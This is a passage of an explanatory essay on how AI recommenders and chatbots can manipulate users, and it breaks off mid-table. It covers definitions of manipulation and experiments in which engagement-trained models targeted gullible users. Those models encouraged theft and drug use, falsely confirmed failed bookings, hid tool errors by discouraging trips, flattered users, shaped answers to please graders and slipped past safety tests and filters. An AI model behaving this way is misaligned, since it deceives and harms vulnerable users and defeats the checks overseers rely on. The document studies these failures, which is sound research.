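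According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts often define manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) and *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) both emphasise objectives that the system hides from the user. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately getting around someone's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Experiments that test only for hidden objectives can miss influence that the user notices but gives in to anyway.

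### Manipulation in plain view

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In an example from Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. She may know what he is doing. In another example, Zaire, who works in online marketing, recognises the targeted adverts for baby products that appear as she nears thirty, but still begins to wonder whether she should have children.

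On Susser and colleagues' account, Janice's father coerced her if she couldn't resist the pressure, and if she could, she gave in to a bad reason. This is consistent, but it means we can't call what he did manipulation, as most people would.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the victim notices. Whether a salesman who plays on a buyer's pride is manipulative would then depend on how alert the buyer is, and the obvious remedy would be to train buyers instead of restraining salesmen. Susser and colleagues can avoid much of this problem by judging practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate people. They do this when they discuss particular companies.

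Klenk's own view is that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method shows that person any reasons they have to do so. Reminders from a meditation app are manipulative if the designers chose them only to raise engagement, but not if they chose them because the reminders show users a reason to meditate, even if the wording is identical.

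This definition covers much advertising and parenting. Klenk accepts that because he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition. A recommender can therefore be manipulative in his sense without anyone having done something wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes two other common accounts. One treats manipulation as trickery, which leads someone to hold a false belief, feel an inappropriate emotion or rely on a bad reason. The other treats it as pressure that falls short of coercion. Neither covers every clear example, because people can manipulate others by nagging without tricking them, or by misdirection without pressuring them. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen concludes that manipulation has no strict definition and that some cases are clearer than others.

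### Applying the idea to AI systems

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, ask how these ideas could apply to a machine whose designers never set out to manipulate anyone. They don't settle on a definition, but they identify four features that one might include, and a difficulty with each:

| Feature | When a system has it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
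| Incentive | Influencing people raises its reward in training | A system may never learn to act on the incentive |
| Intent | It behaves as if it plans how its actions affect an objective | Researchers have no agreed way to measure this |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how it is trying to change her | Most people don't understand how the software they use works |
| Harm | The person would have been better off without the influence | Someone has to decide which changes are bad and what would have happened otherwise |

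A developer can look for an incentive by drawing a diagram of the training setup and checking for a path from the system's actions, through the user's state of mind, to the reward. The break-up example contains such a path because sympathetic questions make the user want to talk, and talking raises the engagement score. Training on whole conversations strengthens the incentive, because a system has more opportunity to change someone over many replies than in one.

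An incentive to influence people isn't always bad. Software that chooses maths exercises needs an incentive to change what students believe about maths in order to be useful. This is why Carroll and colleagues hesitate to call all intentional influence manipulative. But if the definition of manipulation includes harm, someone has to choose a baseline for measuring it. A person's earlier state doesn't work as a baseline, because people change anyway. Another option is to compare her with how she would have been without the recommender, but it is unclear whether that should mean random suggestions, a competitor's app or no app at all.

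### The charge against the nurse's recommender

The charge that the recommender manipulated the nurse has four premises:

1. It steered what he did.
2. It did so by bypassing his deliberation or exploiting a weak point in it.
3. He was unaware of this.
4. The steering served an end other than his own.

Steering is part of a recommender's job, since something has to come first in any list of films and the nurse asked for a suggestion, but that doesn't justify every kind of steering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about nudges with the example of a crowded subway train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who uses the crush to push a rival for a job out of the door. The nurse also didn't ask the recommender to keep him up. It is harder to prove that the recommender made a difference, since he was worried and might have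 stayed up anyway. A researcher would have to compare users like him with users of a version that doesn't ask about their families.

Appealing to someone's feelings doesn't necessarily exploit a weak point. Sadness is a sensible reason to choose *Paddington*, and a graphic advert about texting while driving appeals to fear without being obviously manipulative. The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed the standard that an emotion should suit the situation and attention should go to what matters for the choice. The nurse cares enormously about his mother's illness, but after he has said "no cancer, please", it has little bearing on which film to watch or when to go to bed. If the question kept people talking only when they were tired or low, that would be further evidence of exploitation, but not conclusive, because someone who feels low may have more need to talk.

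The nurse could know that apps compete for attention, as the defender might say everyone does, and still misunderstand why this one asked about his mother. He probably took the question as kindness, or as a way to find a better film. He is unlikely to have guessed that the system learned to ask it because worried people stay longer. For Klenk, even a nurse who knew exactly how the company trained its model could still be a target of manipulation.

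Manipulation doesn't require a conflict of interests, though a conflict makes it more worrying. On Susser and colleagues' account, the friends who posted the articles manipulated the drinker into doing what was good for him, so the company couldn't clear itself by showing that its interests match the nurse's. Those interests may also differ. Some people abandon apps that waste their evenings, which gives the company a reason to serve them well, but others keep using a service they wish they didn't need, like some of the people who turned to chatbots because they couldn't afford therapy. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, argues that a system trained for engagement is optimising the outcomes through which manipulation works, so a good engagement score can't show that the system is harmless.

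### Five test cases

Suppose that in each of these cases someone at the company knows about the behaviour and wants it, so that intent isn't in doubt:

- **Warm wording.** A film recommender begins its replies with "Great choice!" because that opening raised sentiment scores.
- **Comfort food with the reason stated.** A user tells a recipe assistant about her awful day. It suggests macaroni cheese and says, "You sound fed up, so here's something comforting."
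- **Comfort food with the reason hidden.** The assistant suggests the same dish as "popular tonight", but actually chose it because sad users accept rich food more readily.
- **A hook.** A user says goodnight, and the recommender replies, "Before you go, guess which of these films has a twist nobody saw coming."
- **Covert healthy steering.** A shopping assistant infers that a user is overweight and puts a low-sugar cereal first without telling her why.

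| Case | Susser and colleagues | Klenk | Carroll and colleagues' feature most in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm wording | Probably not manipulation | Manipulation | Harm |
| Comfort food, reason stated | Not manipulation | Depends on why the assistant states the reason | Covertness |
| Comfort food, reason hidden | Manipulation | Manipulation | Harm |
| Hook | Probably not manipulation | Manipulation | Covertness |
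| Covert healthy steering | Manipulation | Manipulation | Harm |

These verdicts apply the definitions to new cases, and their authors might quibble with some of them.

The two versions of the macaroni cheese differ mainly in what the user can find out. A recommender can't state every reason for every suggestion, and leaving reasons out is usually harmless because a user can assume that a dish suits what she asked for. It becomes concealment when the true reason is one she wouldn't expect. If the recommender does explain its choice, an honest explanation has to include the reason that decided it. "Something comforting" could be true and still leave out that the assistant chose the dish because sad users will pay more for it.

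Susser and colleagues discuss a close parallel to the hook. When Uber's drivers tried to log off, the app asked whether they were sure and told them how close they were to an earnings target. Susser and colleagues judge this not to be manipulative, because the drivers could see what was happening and Uber hadn't targeted them much as individuals. The researchers would worry if Uber timed the messages for when a driver had unpaid bills. By that standard, the hook becomes manipulative if the recommender saves it for evenings when the user seems lonely.

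On Klenk's account, the hook is manipulative even without such timing, because the company chose it to keep her there, whether or not she had a reason to stay. Carroll and colleagues suggest that someone who is aware of an influence and doesn't assent to it is being coerced. That fits the hook badly, because a user who can close the app has hardly been coerced. Klenk's account seems the most natural here.

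The cereal case separates manipulation from harm. Susser and colleagues would say that the assistant undermines the user's control over her own decision even if her health improves. Klenk would also call this manipulation, but could add that it may be permissible. A definition of manipulation that required harm would exclude the case, unless losing control over a decision is itself a harm.

The disagreement affects what a company should do about these cases. If the problem is that the influence is hidden, the company can fix it by telling users what the system is doing and why. That won't be enough if the problem is carelessness, and the company will have to change how it selects replies.

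### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Perhaps nobody at the company chose the question about the nurse's mother. Training may have made it more likely because it scored well. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) argues that standard accounts of manipulation assume an intention or attitude that nobody can identify in many cases of algorithmic curation. Graff concludes that ethicists should analyse such influence differently.

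But dropping the requirement of intention altogether would count some influence as manipulation when it isn't. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes a case in which another person triggers Daniel's sudden desire to get drunk and relive the excitement of an old relationship. The influence bypasses his reasoning, but the other person hasn't manipulated him.

The recommender's question became common because people responded to it, whereas the person who affected Daniel wasn't acting on his response. Carroll and colleagues' idea of intent captures this difference without assuming that the system has a mind. They distinguish behaviour that is part of a systematic pattern aimed at an outcome from behaviour that happens by chance, such as a reply the system tries once while exploring.

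They also describe testing for such a pattern by changing the effect of a behaviour and seeing whether the system adapts. A developer could train two copies of the recommender on simulated users. In the first copy's simulation, worried users stay longer when the system asks about their families, and in the second copy's they don't. If the first copy learns to ask in 30% of conversations with worried users and the second in 5%, the first asks mostly because the question keeps people talking. This would show what the training favours, though real users might respond differently.

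Carroll and colleagues stress that attributing intent to the system doesn't excuse the company. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a human manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. A company fits that description if it rewards its model for each minute of conversation and never checks how the model prolongs conversations. If an employee notices the pattern in the logs and the company leaves the model running, the intent is human and of the ordinary kind. It then matters much less whether the software itself "manipulates" or, as some philosophers prefer, exerts a "manipulation-like" influence.

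### Whether warmth is itself suspect

A recommender trained to improve users' moods will probably become warmer. Klenk's account counts even "Great choice!" as manipulation, which seems harsh. Cohen points out that people constantly use non-rational means to put each other at ease, and that social life depends on it. The more serious worry is sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

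Researchers can easily mistake warmth for sycophancy, as Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) show in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*. They took Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict, and looked at replies that said they were. They scored each reply on four common signs of social sycophancy, such as validating the person's feelings and sounding positive. They also scored it for receptiveness, meaning language that shows a willingness to engage with another person's view even while disagreeing. The two scores correlated at 0.64. When a model rewrote human comments to be more receptive, it kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored much higher for sycophancy.

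Isley and colleagues then asked 200 people to compare original replies with more receptive versions that reached the same verdict. On a seven-point quality scale, the receptive versions of human comments scored 1.50 points higher. For model-written replies, the gain was only 0.13, perhaps because the originals were already fairly receptive. People who thought the poster was in the wrong also preferred the receptive versions, so sympathy with the poster doesn't explain the result. But the participants only predicted which reply the poster would listen to, and nobody measured whether receptive criticism changes what people do.

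Telling a model to be more receptive can also make it more lenient towards the user. On the paper's scale, 0.5 means that a model assigns the same blame whether the user tells the story or the model reads it in the third person, and a higher score means that it goes easier on the user. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models instead answered first and then reworded the answer without changing the judgement, they became much more receptive but scored only 0.48 and 0.50.

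A user's mood can have a similar effect. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven somewhat older models 200 posts from the same forum, once as a narrator's story to evaluate and once as a message from the user. When addressing the user, the models withheld between 28% and 46% of the criticism they had made of the narrator. The prompts may account for some of this, since only the narrator version explicitly asked for an evaluation. But for most models the gap grew when the researchers added information about the user's emotional state and left the post unchanged. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it grew by 17 to 25 percentage points. Loneliness and distress had particularly large effects.

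These findings suggest judging a warm recommender by whether its advice gets worse when it tries to please. The assistant could be both warm and useful by telling the man who asked about a jacket for his interview, "I can see why you like it, and the colour suits you, but I'd wear something smarter." If it instead calls the jacket perfect because he mentioned a miserable week, he doesn't get the advice he needed.

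A developer could adapt Isley and colleagues' method by having the system decide its advice before its wording. A reward for sentiment shift doesn't separate the effects of the two, because the man's mood may improve from the friendly tone or from hearing that he can wear the jacket.

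## How training on user reactions can produce manipulation

A recommender trained on a user's reactions can increase its reward by finding suggestions that suit her better, or by changing her so that she reacts more favourably to what it suggests. The reward depends only on her reaction, so training favours whichever method improves that reaction.

Suppose a user likes quiet dramas, and a recommender receives a reward of 0.6 per turn for suggesting them. If it instead pushes true crime for three turns, it receives only 0.4 per turn. By the fourth turn the user has acquired a taste for true crime, and the recommender receives 0.9 per turn from then on.

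| | Turns 1–3 | Turns 4–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve her present taste | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 | 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Shift her taste first | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 | 7 × 0.9 = 6.3 | 7.5 |

A learner that looks one turn ahead keeps suggesting dramas, because that scores 0.6 and shifting her taste scores 0.4. Over ten turns, the totals are 6.0 for dramas and 7.5 for shifting her taste, so a learner that looks that far ahead shifts it. The two plans tie at five turns, so with these numbers any learner that looks more than five turns ahead scores higher by shifting her taste.

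This is a preference shift, a change in what a user wants caused by the system's behaviour. Such a change can be welcome. Many people, for example, are grateful to whoever introduced them to jazz. But the total of 7.5 is the same whether she is glad of her new taste or wishes she could stop watching programmes about murder.

### Simulated recommenders that change their users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, showed that a standard learning algorithm can discover such a plan by itself. Their simulated recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source, and earned a point for every click. The researchers designed the partisan users so that each article from the opposing side made them more likely to click on articles from their own, a simplified version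 of an effect that earlier studies had reported on social media.

The recommender learned a plan with three phases. With a left-wing user, it recommended centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed the user's politics. In the second quarter it recommended mostly right-wing articles, although the user rarely clicked on them. It then switched to left-wing articles for the second half, and these drew extra clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but didn't use the plan on centrists because they lacked the weakness it exploited. The plan also worked on users whose preferences had not appeared in training.

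A much simpler program scored about as well by recommending sources at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever had done best. So the recommender could have scored well without polarising anyone, yet it learned the polarising strategy every time the researchers retrained it. The simulation isn't evidence of how easily real people become polarised, because Kasirzadeh and Evans chose how easily the simulated users would. But it does show that the algorithm will find a weakness of this kind if there is one and exploiting it increases the reward.

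A recommender can also raise its average satisfaction score by changing who uses it. If half of its users are happy with 80% of suggestions and the other half with 40%, the average is 60%. If the less satisfied half leave, the average rises to 80%, although nobody gets better suggestions. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) treats this and shifts in users' preferences as two forms of one problem, in which an algorithm changes the data that will later determine its score.

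### Why looking less far ahead is only a partial fix

One possible remedy for the problem in the ten-turn example is to train the recommender to consider only the user's next reaction. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that this removes some harmful influence but leaves or even encourages other kinds.

In one of the paper's examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points when it shows him one. But seeing it also turns him into a believer, and the system gains 100 points for each one it shows him after that. It breaks even on the second turn and comes out ahead from the third, so a system that looks only one or two turns ahead gains nothing by showing him the first. The paper also proves a more general result for a simplified setting in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and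 can't go back after changing. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that maximises the person's reactions as they occur will always bring about the change, provided it looks far enough ahead.

A longer horizon can, however, help a system learn to avoid clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead always chooses it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A film recommender that counts only the next reply would gain nothing by spending three turns on true crime, but it would still gain by overselling tonight's film.

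Keeping a system short-sighted is also harder than it looks. Krueger and colleagues built a small game in which cooperating loses a program half a point now and gains it a full point on the next turn. A program that maximizes only its current turn's score should never cooperate, and programs trained in the ordinary way almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this addition, the programs often cooperated, apparently because copies that had cooperated earlier had higher scores when the selection took place.

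The same method had a similar effect in a simulation of news recommendation. It made the recommender accurate sooner and changed readers' interests faster and further. Some change was inevitable because showing an article in the simulation always increased interest in its topic, but selecting among copies of the recommender added to the change. A company does something similar by hand if it trains several short-sighted recommenders and keeps the one with the best retention after a month.

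Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that each program's investment benefited another. That worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

### Language models trained on simulated users

These recommenders could only choose items. A language model also chooses what to say about them, which gives it many more ways to influence someone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns when it trains on ratings from the people it talks to. They used four kinds of conversation:

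| Environment | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants approval for something harmful, such as drinking, gambling or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Say the booking went through, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Action advice | A user can't decide whether to try something risky for the first time | Leave out the risks |
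| Political questions | A user's question gives away their politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The training method was Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from separate examples of good and bad replies. This suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, because users rarely compare two replies to the same message. In each round, the chatbot held conversations of one or two turns with simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 as the user might. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. KTO then updated the chatbot for the next round.

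The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. At the start, almost all its answers were acceptable, apart from some in action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Google's Gemma-2 models showed the same pattern at all three sizes tested, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wrote that she was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever, told her it was only borrowing, and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

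#### Targeting a small minority

In those runs every simulated user was gameable, meaning that the chatbot could get positive feedback from them by harmful means. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy conversations, since many people would give a chatbot negative feedback for encouraging them to steal. They therefore repeated the experiment with a mix of gameable and non-gameable users. Each user had a short profile like those a memory feature stores. The profiles described gameable users as, for instance, easily convinced by the therapist, and the others as independent.

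Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and behaved well with nearly everyone else. The researchers trained another model with 10% gameable users, and a small change in a user's profile could reverse its advice. A restaurant owner, three days off methamphetamine and exhausted, asked whether to take a small amount to get through the week. The model told him to take it when his profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but urged him not to when it described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family.

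The model could also identify gameable users from profiles that didn't mention gullibility. In another test, half the users were gameable, and their profiles differed from the others' only in favourite colour. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to people who liked red and sound advice to people who liked blue. When both groups started with identical messages and profiles, the model could distinguish them only by their later messages, and it made more mistakes. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

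#### Why averages hide it

Suppose normal replies earn an average reward of 0.7 from everyone, while harmful replies earn 0.9 from gameable users and 0.1 from the rest. If 2% of users are gameable, the averages are:

| Policy | Calculation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Normal replies to everyone | 0.7 | 0.700 |
| Harmful replies to everyone | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 | 0.116 |
| Harmful replies to gameable users only | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.7 | 0.704 |

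No developer would release the version that harms everyone, but the version that targets the 2% of users who are gameable looks very slightly better than the safe one. If the reward is the share of replies that users approve of, the difference is 0.004, and by the usual rule of thumb a developer would need about 210,000 people in each group to detect it. A developer who did detect it would take it for an improvement. Reading conversations might not reveal the problem either, since someone who checks 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing no gameable users.

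Targeting is difficult because a harmful reply scores higher on average than a normal one only if the user is more than 75% likely to be gameable. The loss from misjudging an ordinary user (0.6) is three times the gain from exploiting a gameable one (0.2). If 2% of users are gameable, reaching 75% takes evidence that is 147 times as common among gameable users as among others. Williams and colleagues' profiles supplied such evidence almost directly. In the favourite-colour test, half the users were gameable, so much weaker evidence would have been enough. A real recommender would have to find its evidence in the conversation or in a profile, such as the notes on goals and fears in ChatGPT's memory.

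Standard tests, two for sycophancy and one for toxic language, did not detect the manipulative behaviour of the trained models. Even models trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as the original Llama, and when only 2% of users were gameable, there was no difference. The test questions don't come from users who seem gullible, so they rarely trigger the behaviour.

#### The objection that the users were simulated

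No real people took part in these experiments, and parts of the set-up were artificial. The booking tool always failed, and in action advice the simulated user had a good time after taking the risk and so rated the chatbot well. A language model playing a gullible person may also be much easier to win over than a real one.

Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a small share of real users to give this sort of feedback, and that some surely do. People like to hear that they are right, and they rate a reply before they see its consequences. They also can't see everything a chatbot does, so careful users could give a thumbs-up to a false "You're booked!" as easily as gullible ones. Williams and colleagues also cite a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.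 Repeating the Williams experiment on real people would mean repeatedly releasing chatbots that might encourage users to relapse.

This is good evidence that the behaviour could happen outside a simulation, but it doesn't show how often it would. Every conversation in the simulation got a rating, whereas real users rarely give one, so a model would take longer to learn about a group that makes up 2% of users.

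### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case with real users began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that users sometimes favour agreeable replies and that the new signal probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. But the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the model's main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

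OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, though none of those it required before release measured sycophancy. Its A/B tests, which compared ratings and usage between a small group of users given the new version and everyone else, were also favourable. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

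This is weaker evidence than an experiment because nobody has shown what the thumbs signal would have done by itself. But it does show that a developer can withdraw a version within days even though it did well with real users in ratings and usage. The flattery was fairly easy to notice because so many people received it. If the model had flattered only the 2% of users most likely to reward it, Sunday's figures might have looked fine.

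OpenAI blamed the episode on too much focus on short-term feedback in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help where people tire of flattery as they do of clickbait. But it could make things worse where the system can change what satisfies people, as in the true-crime example.

Williams and colleagues mention the possibility that training on user feedback contributed to the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm. These cases occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on such feedback, including Chai's. These platforms also attract lonely people looking for company, so the overlap doesn't show that the training was responsible.

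### Whether implicit signals are easier to game

The thumbs-up data used in the GPT-4o update and the ratings in Williams and colleagues' simulation are both explicit feedback. A recommender trained on reading time and mood instead might be easier or harder to corrupt.

Manipulation of gameable users may be harder to learn from implicit signals than from ratings, because everybody gives implicit signals, while ratings come from a self-selected few. If the 2% of users who are gameable rate one reply in ten, and everyone else rates one in a hundred, the gameable users supply about 17% of all ratings. With reading time, their share would be closer to 2%, unless they also use the system far more than other people. Implicit signals are also noisy, which makes a small advantage from manipulation harder to learn.

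However, a rating requires a judgement, and the user can refuse to give a good rating. The nurse who was still talking at midnight would probably not have given a thumbs-up for being kept from his bed, but his minutes counted as approval anyway. A harmful reply has to seem good to the user to get a thumbs-up, but it can keep him talking through worry or irritation as well as pleasure. Many more than 2% of people are therefore likely to be gameable when the feedback is engagement, because most people have stayed up too late with a phone.

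Rewarding sentiment shift adds another weak point, because a system can exploit the sentiment classifier rather than manipulate the user. A recommender might learn to ask "Isn't that great?" because people tend to answer "Yes, great!", which the classifier scores as an improved mood. Users would find this tiresome, but it would not affect their judgement much.

Overall, implicit signals seem easier to game. Noise in the signals offers less protection as a company collects more data, and more data doesn't supply the judgement they lack. This conclusion is based on how the signals work, since none of these experiments directly compared the two kinds of training.

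### Emotional cues and longer training

Models treat emotional users differently even before anyone trains them on engagement. In experiments with Reddit posts, Li and colleagues gave models the user's mood either in a note in the system's instructions, much as a memory feature would, or in an earlier chat message. In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as someone who had been a jerk to him at college, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. When the post was presented as a stranger's story, a model described his conduct as highly unethical. When the juror was the user, it said only that he might have disclosed the connection. When a note added that he had been feeling sad lately, it responded that it was natural to have feelings about the outcome.

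That last reply doesn't endorse what he did. Li and colleagues call this evasive sycophancy, and they found that emotional context often led models to avoid giving a verdict instead of agreeing outright. A man who asks whether his jacket will do for an interview might hear only that it's great he is putting so much thought into it.

The study varied the prompt and did no training, so it can't show that rewards cause this behavior. But training can amplify it, because KTO and PPO both make some of a model's existing replies more common. If lonely or distressed users' next messages are more positive after softer replies, a reward for sentiment shift would reinforce those replies.

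Longer training may also make a model more responsive to whatever earns reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capability, without safety training. They tested how far each version's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's output. They trained some copies on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and other copies on documents in which these preferences were reversed. Each copy then got a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

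| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when they said it rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the late versions also followed the grader's supposed coding style preferences more than the early versions did, while results on conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little.

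These tests did not involve conversational recommenders, so the result applies to them only by analogy. When a recommender is trained on engagement, the reward model is the grader. If long training has the same effect there, the recommender would learn to look for whatever the reward model scores highly, so it wouldn't need to discover each trick separately. Honesty tests would also be less informative. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model can score well on a safety test because it predicts that the test will reward good behaviour.

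### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to keep the benefits of user feedback without the harm. One was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. This made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when the examples were as much as 75% of the data. But it improved the models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

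The other approach used a second model, GPT-4o mini, to read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. The researchers tried four versions of this filter, including one that scored each conversation for harm from 1 to 5 and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting.

In booking assistance, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had gone through. The chatbot then learned to talk people out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users never learned about the error, so they had no reason to complain. Hiding the error this way is arguably worse than lying about the booking, because the user would have discovered the lie at the airport. The filter let these replies through even though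 it had been told that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding one was deceptive.

The filter was much more accurate on therapy talk, and the conversations it let through were mostly harmless. But the chatbot learned from the remaining borderline cases to encourage harmful behaviour. Filters have improved since 2024 along with the models that run them, and a current one would probably detect the remark about the weather. It would still have trouble detecting a reply that is harmful only because of who receives it, such as a cheerful shopping suggestion to someone who can't stop spending.

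### Changing what the system optimises

A more fundamental fix would be to stop rewarding the reaction of a person whom the system may have changed. The difficulty is deciding whose judgement should replace it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. They compare eight objectives for such cases and find a flaw in each:

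| Whose judgement counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Rewards any influence that leaves her content |
| The user's at the start | Holds her to wishes she may have outgrown |
| The user's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping her do better than that |
| The user's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
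| The user's at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Still permits quick tricks such as clickbait |
| That of one version of her, which the developer picks | Somebody has to pick it |
| That of every version she could become, each of which must be at least as happy with the system as without it | Doing nothing may be the only option that qualifies |

They place recommenders that use reinforcement learning in the top row, and the standard training of chatbots on human ratings closest to the second.

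*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested a way of scoring each suggestion against three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, the ones she started with, and the ones she would have developed naturally. The paper approximates the natural ones by simulating how her preferences would change if a recommender chose items at random. The recommender being trained loses points if a suggestion pleases her only because of changes it caused in her preferences.

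In the true-crime example, suppose her taste would have stayed the same without the recommender. Dramas then score 6.0 on each of the three measures, for a total of 18.0. True crime scores 7.5 by her taste as it develops, but only 4.0 on each of the other two measures, because it scores 0.4 a turn for ten turns by her original taste. Its total is 15.5, so the learner that looks ten turns ahead now recommends dramas.

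The researchers tried this on simulated users whose preferences were open to influence. The table shows rewards over ten steps:

| | One step ahead, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, by current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

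Without the penalty, the long-horizon system drove nearly all users towards the same narrow set of preferences, and its choices were worth nothing to them by their original standards. The penalty kept their preferences much closer to where they started and to where they would have drifted naturally. The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised system had trained on that sum. Engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. This is a larger loss than the "slight" one the paper describes, and few companies would accept it voluntarily.

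A company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so it would have to estimate them from their choices. Carroll and colleagues tested this too, with a model of users that learned only from past choices, and the penalised system still performed much better. But the method has to assume how preferences lead to choices, and the simulated users followed fairly simple rules. Real people also change their minds because of what they learn about the world, and modelling that would take far more data.

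Random suggestions are also an odd standard for what is natural, because nobody develops a taste in films by watching titles chosen at random. The penalty applies to any shift that the researchers haven't listed as safe, so it treats a user who came to love silent films the same as one who got hooked on true crime. A developer could exempt changes that a user asks for, such as "get me into silent films", but most people don't know in advance which tastes they would be glad to acquire.

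## How far conversational recommenders change what people choose

Simulated users are only as easy to influence as researchers make them, so measuring the size of the problem requires experiments with real people. These could measure how much a conversational recommender changes people's choices when it is instructed to, or when it has been trained on engagement without any such instruction. Nearly all the human evidence is about instructed systems. It suggests how much influence a recommender could learn to exert, but a model that can sell a book when instructed won't necessarily learn to do so from training on users' reading times and moods.

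### Steering people towards sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,012 Americans who read e-books chose a book to keep from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five models that were at the frontier in early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

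| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
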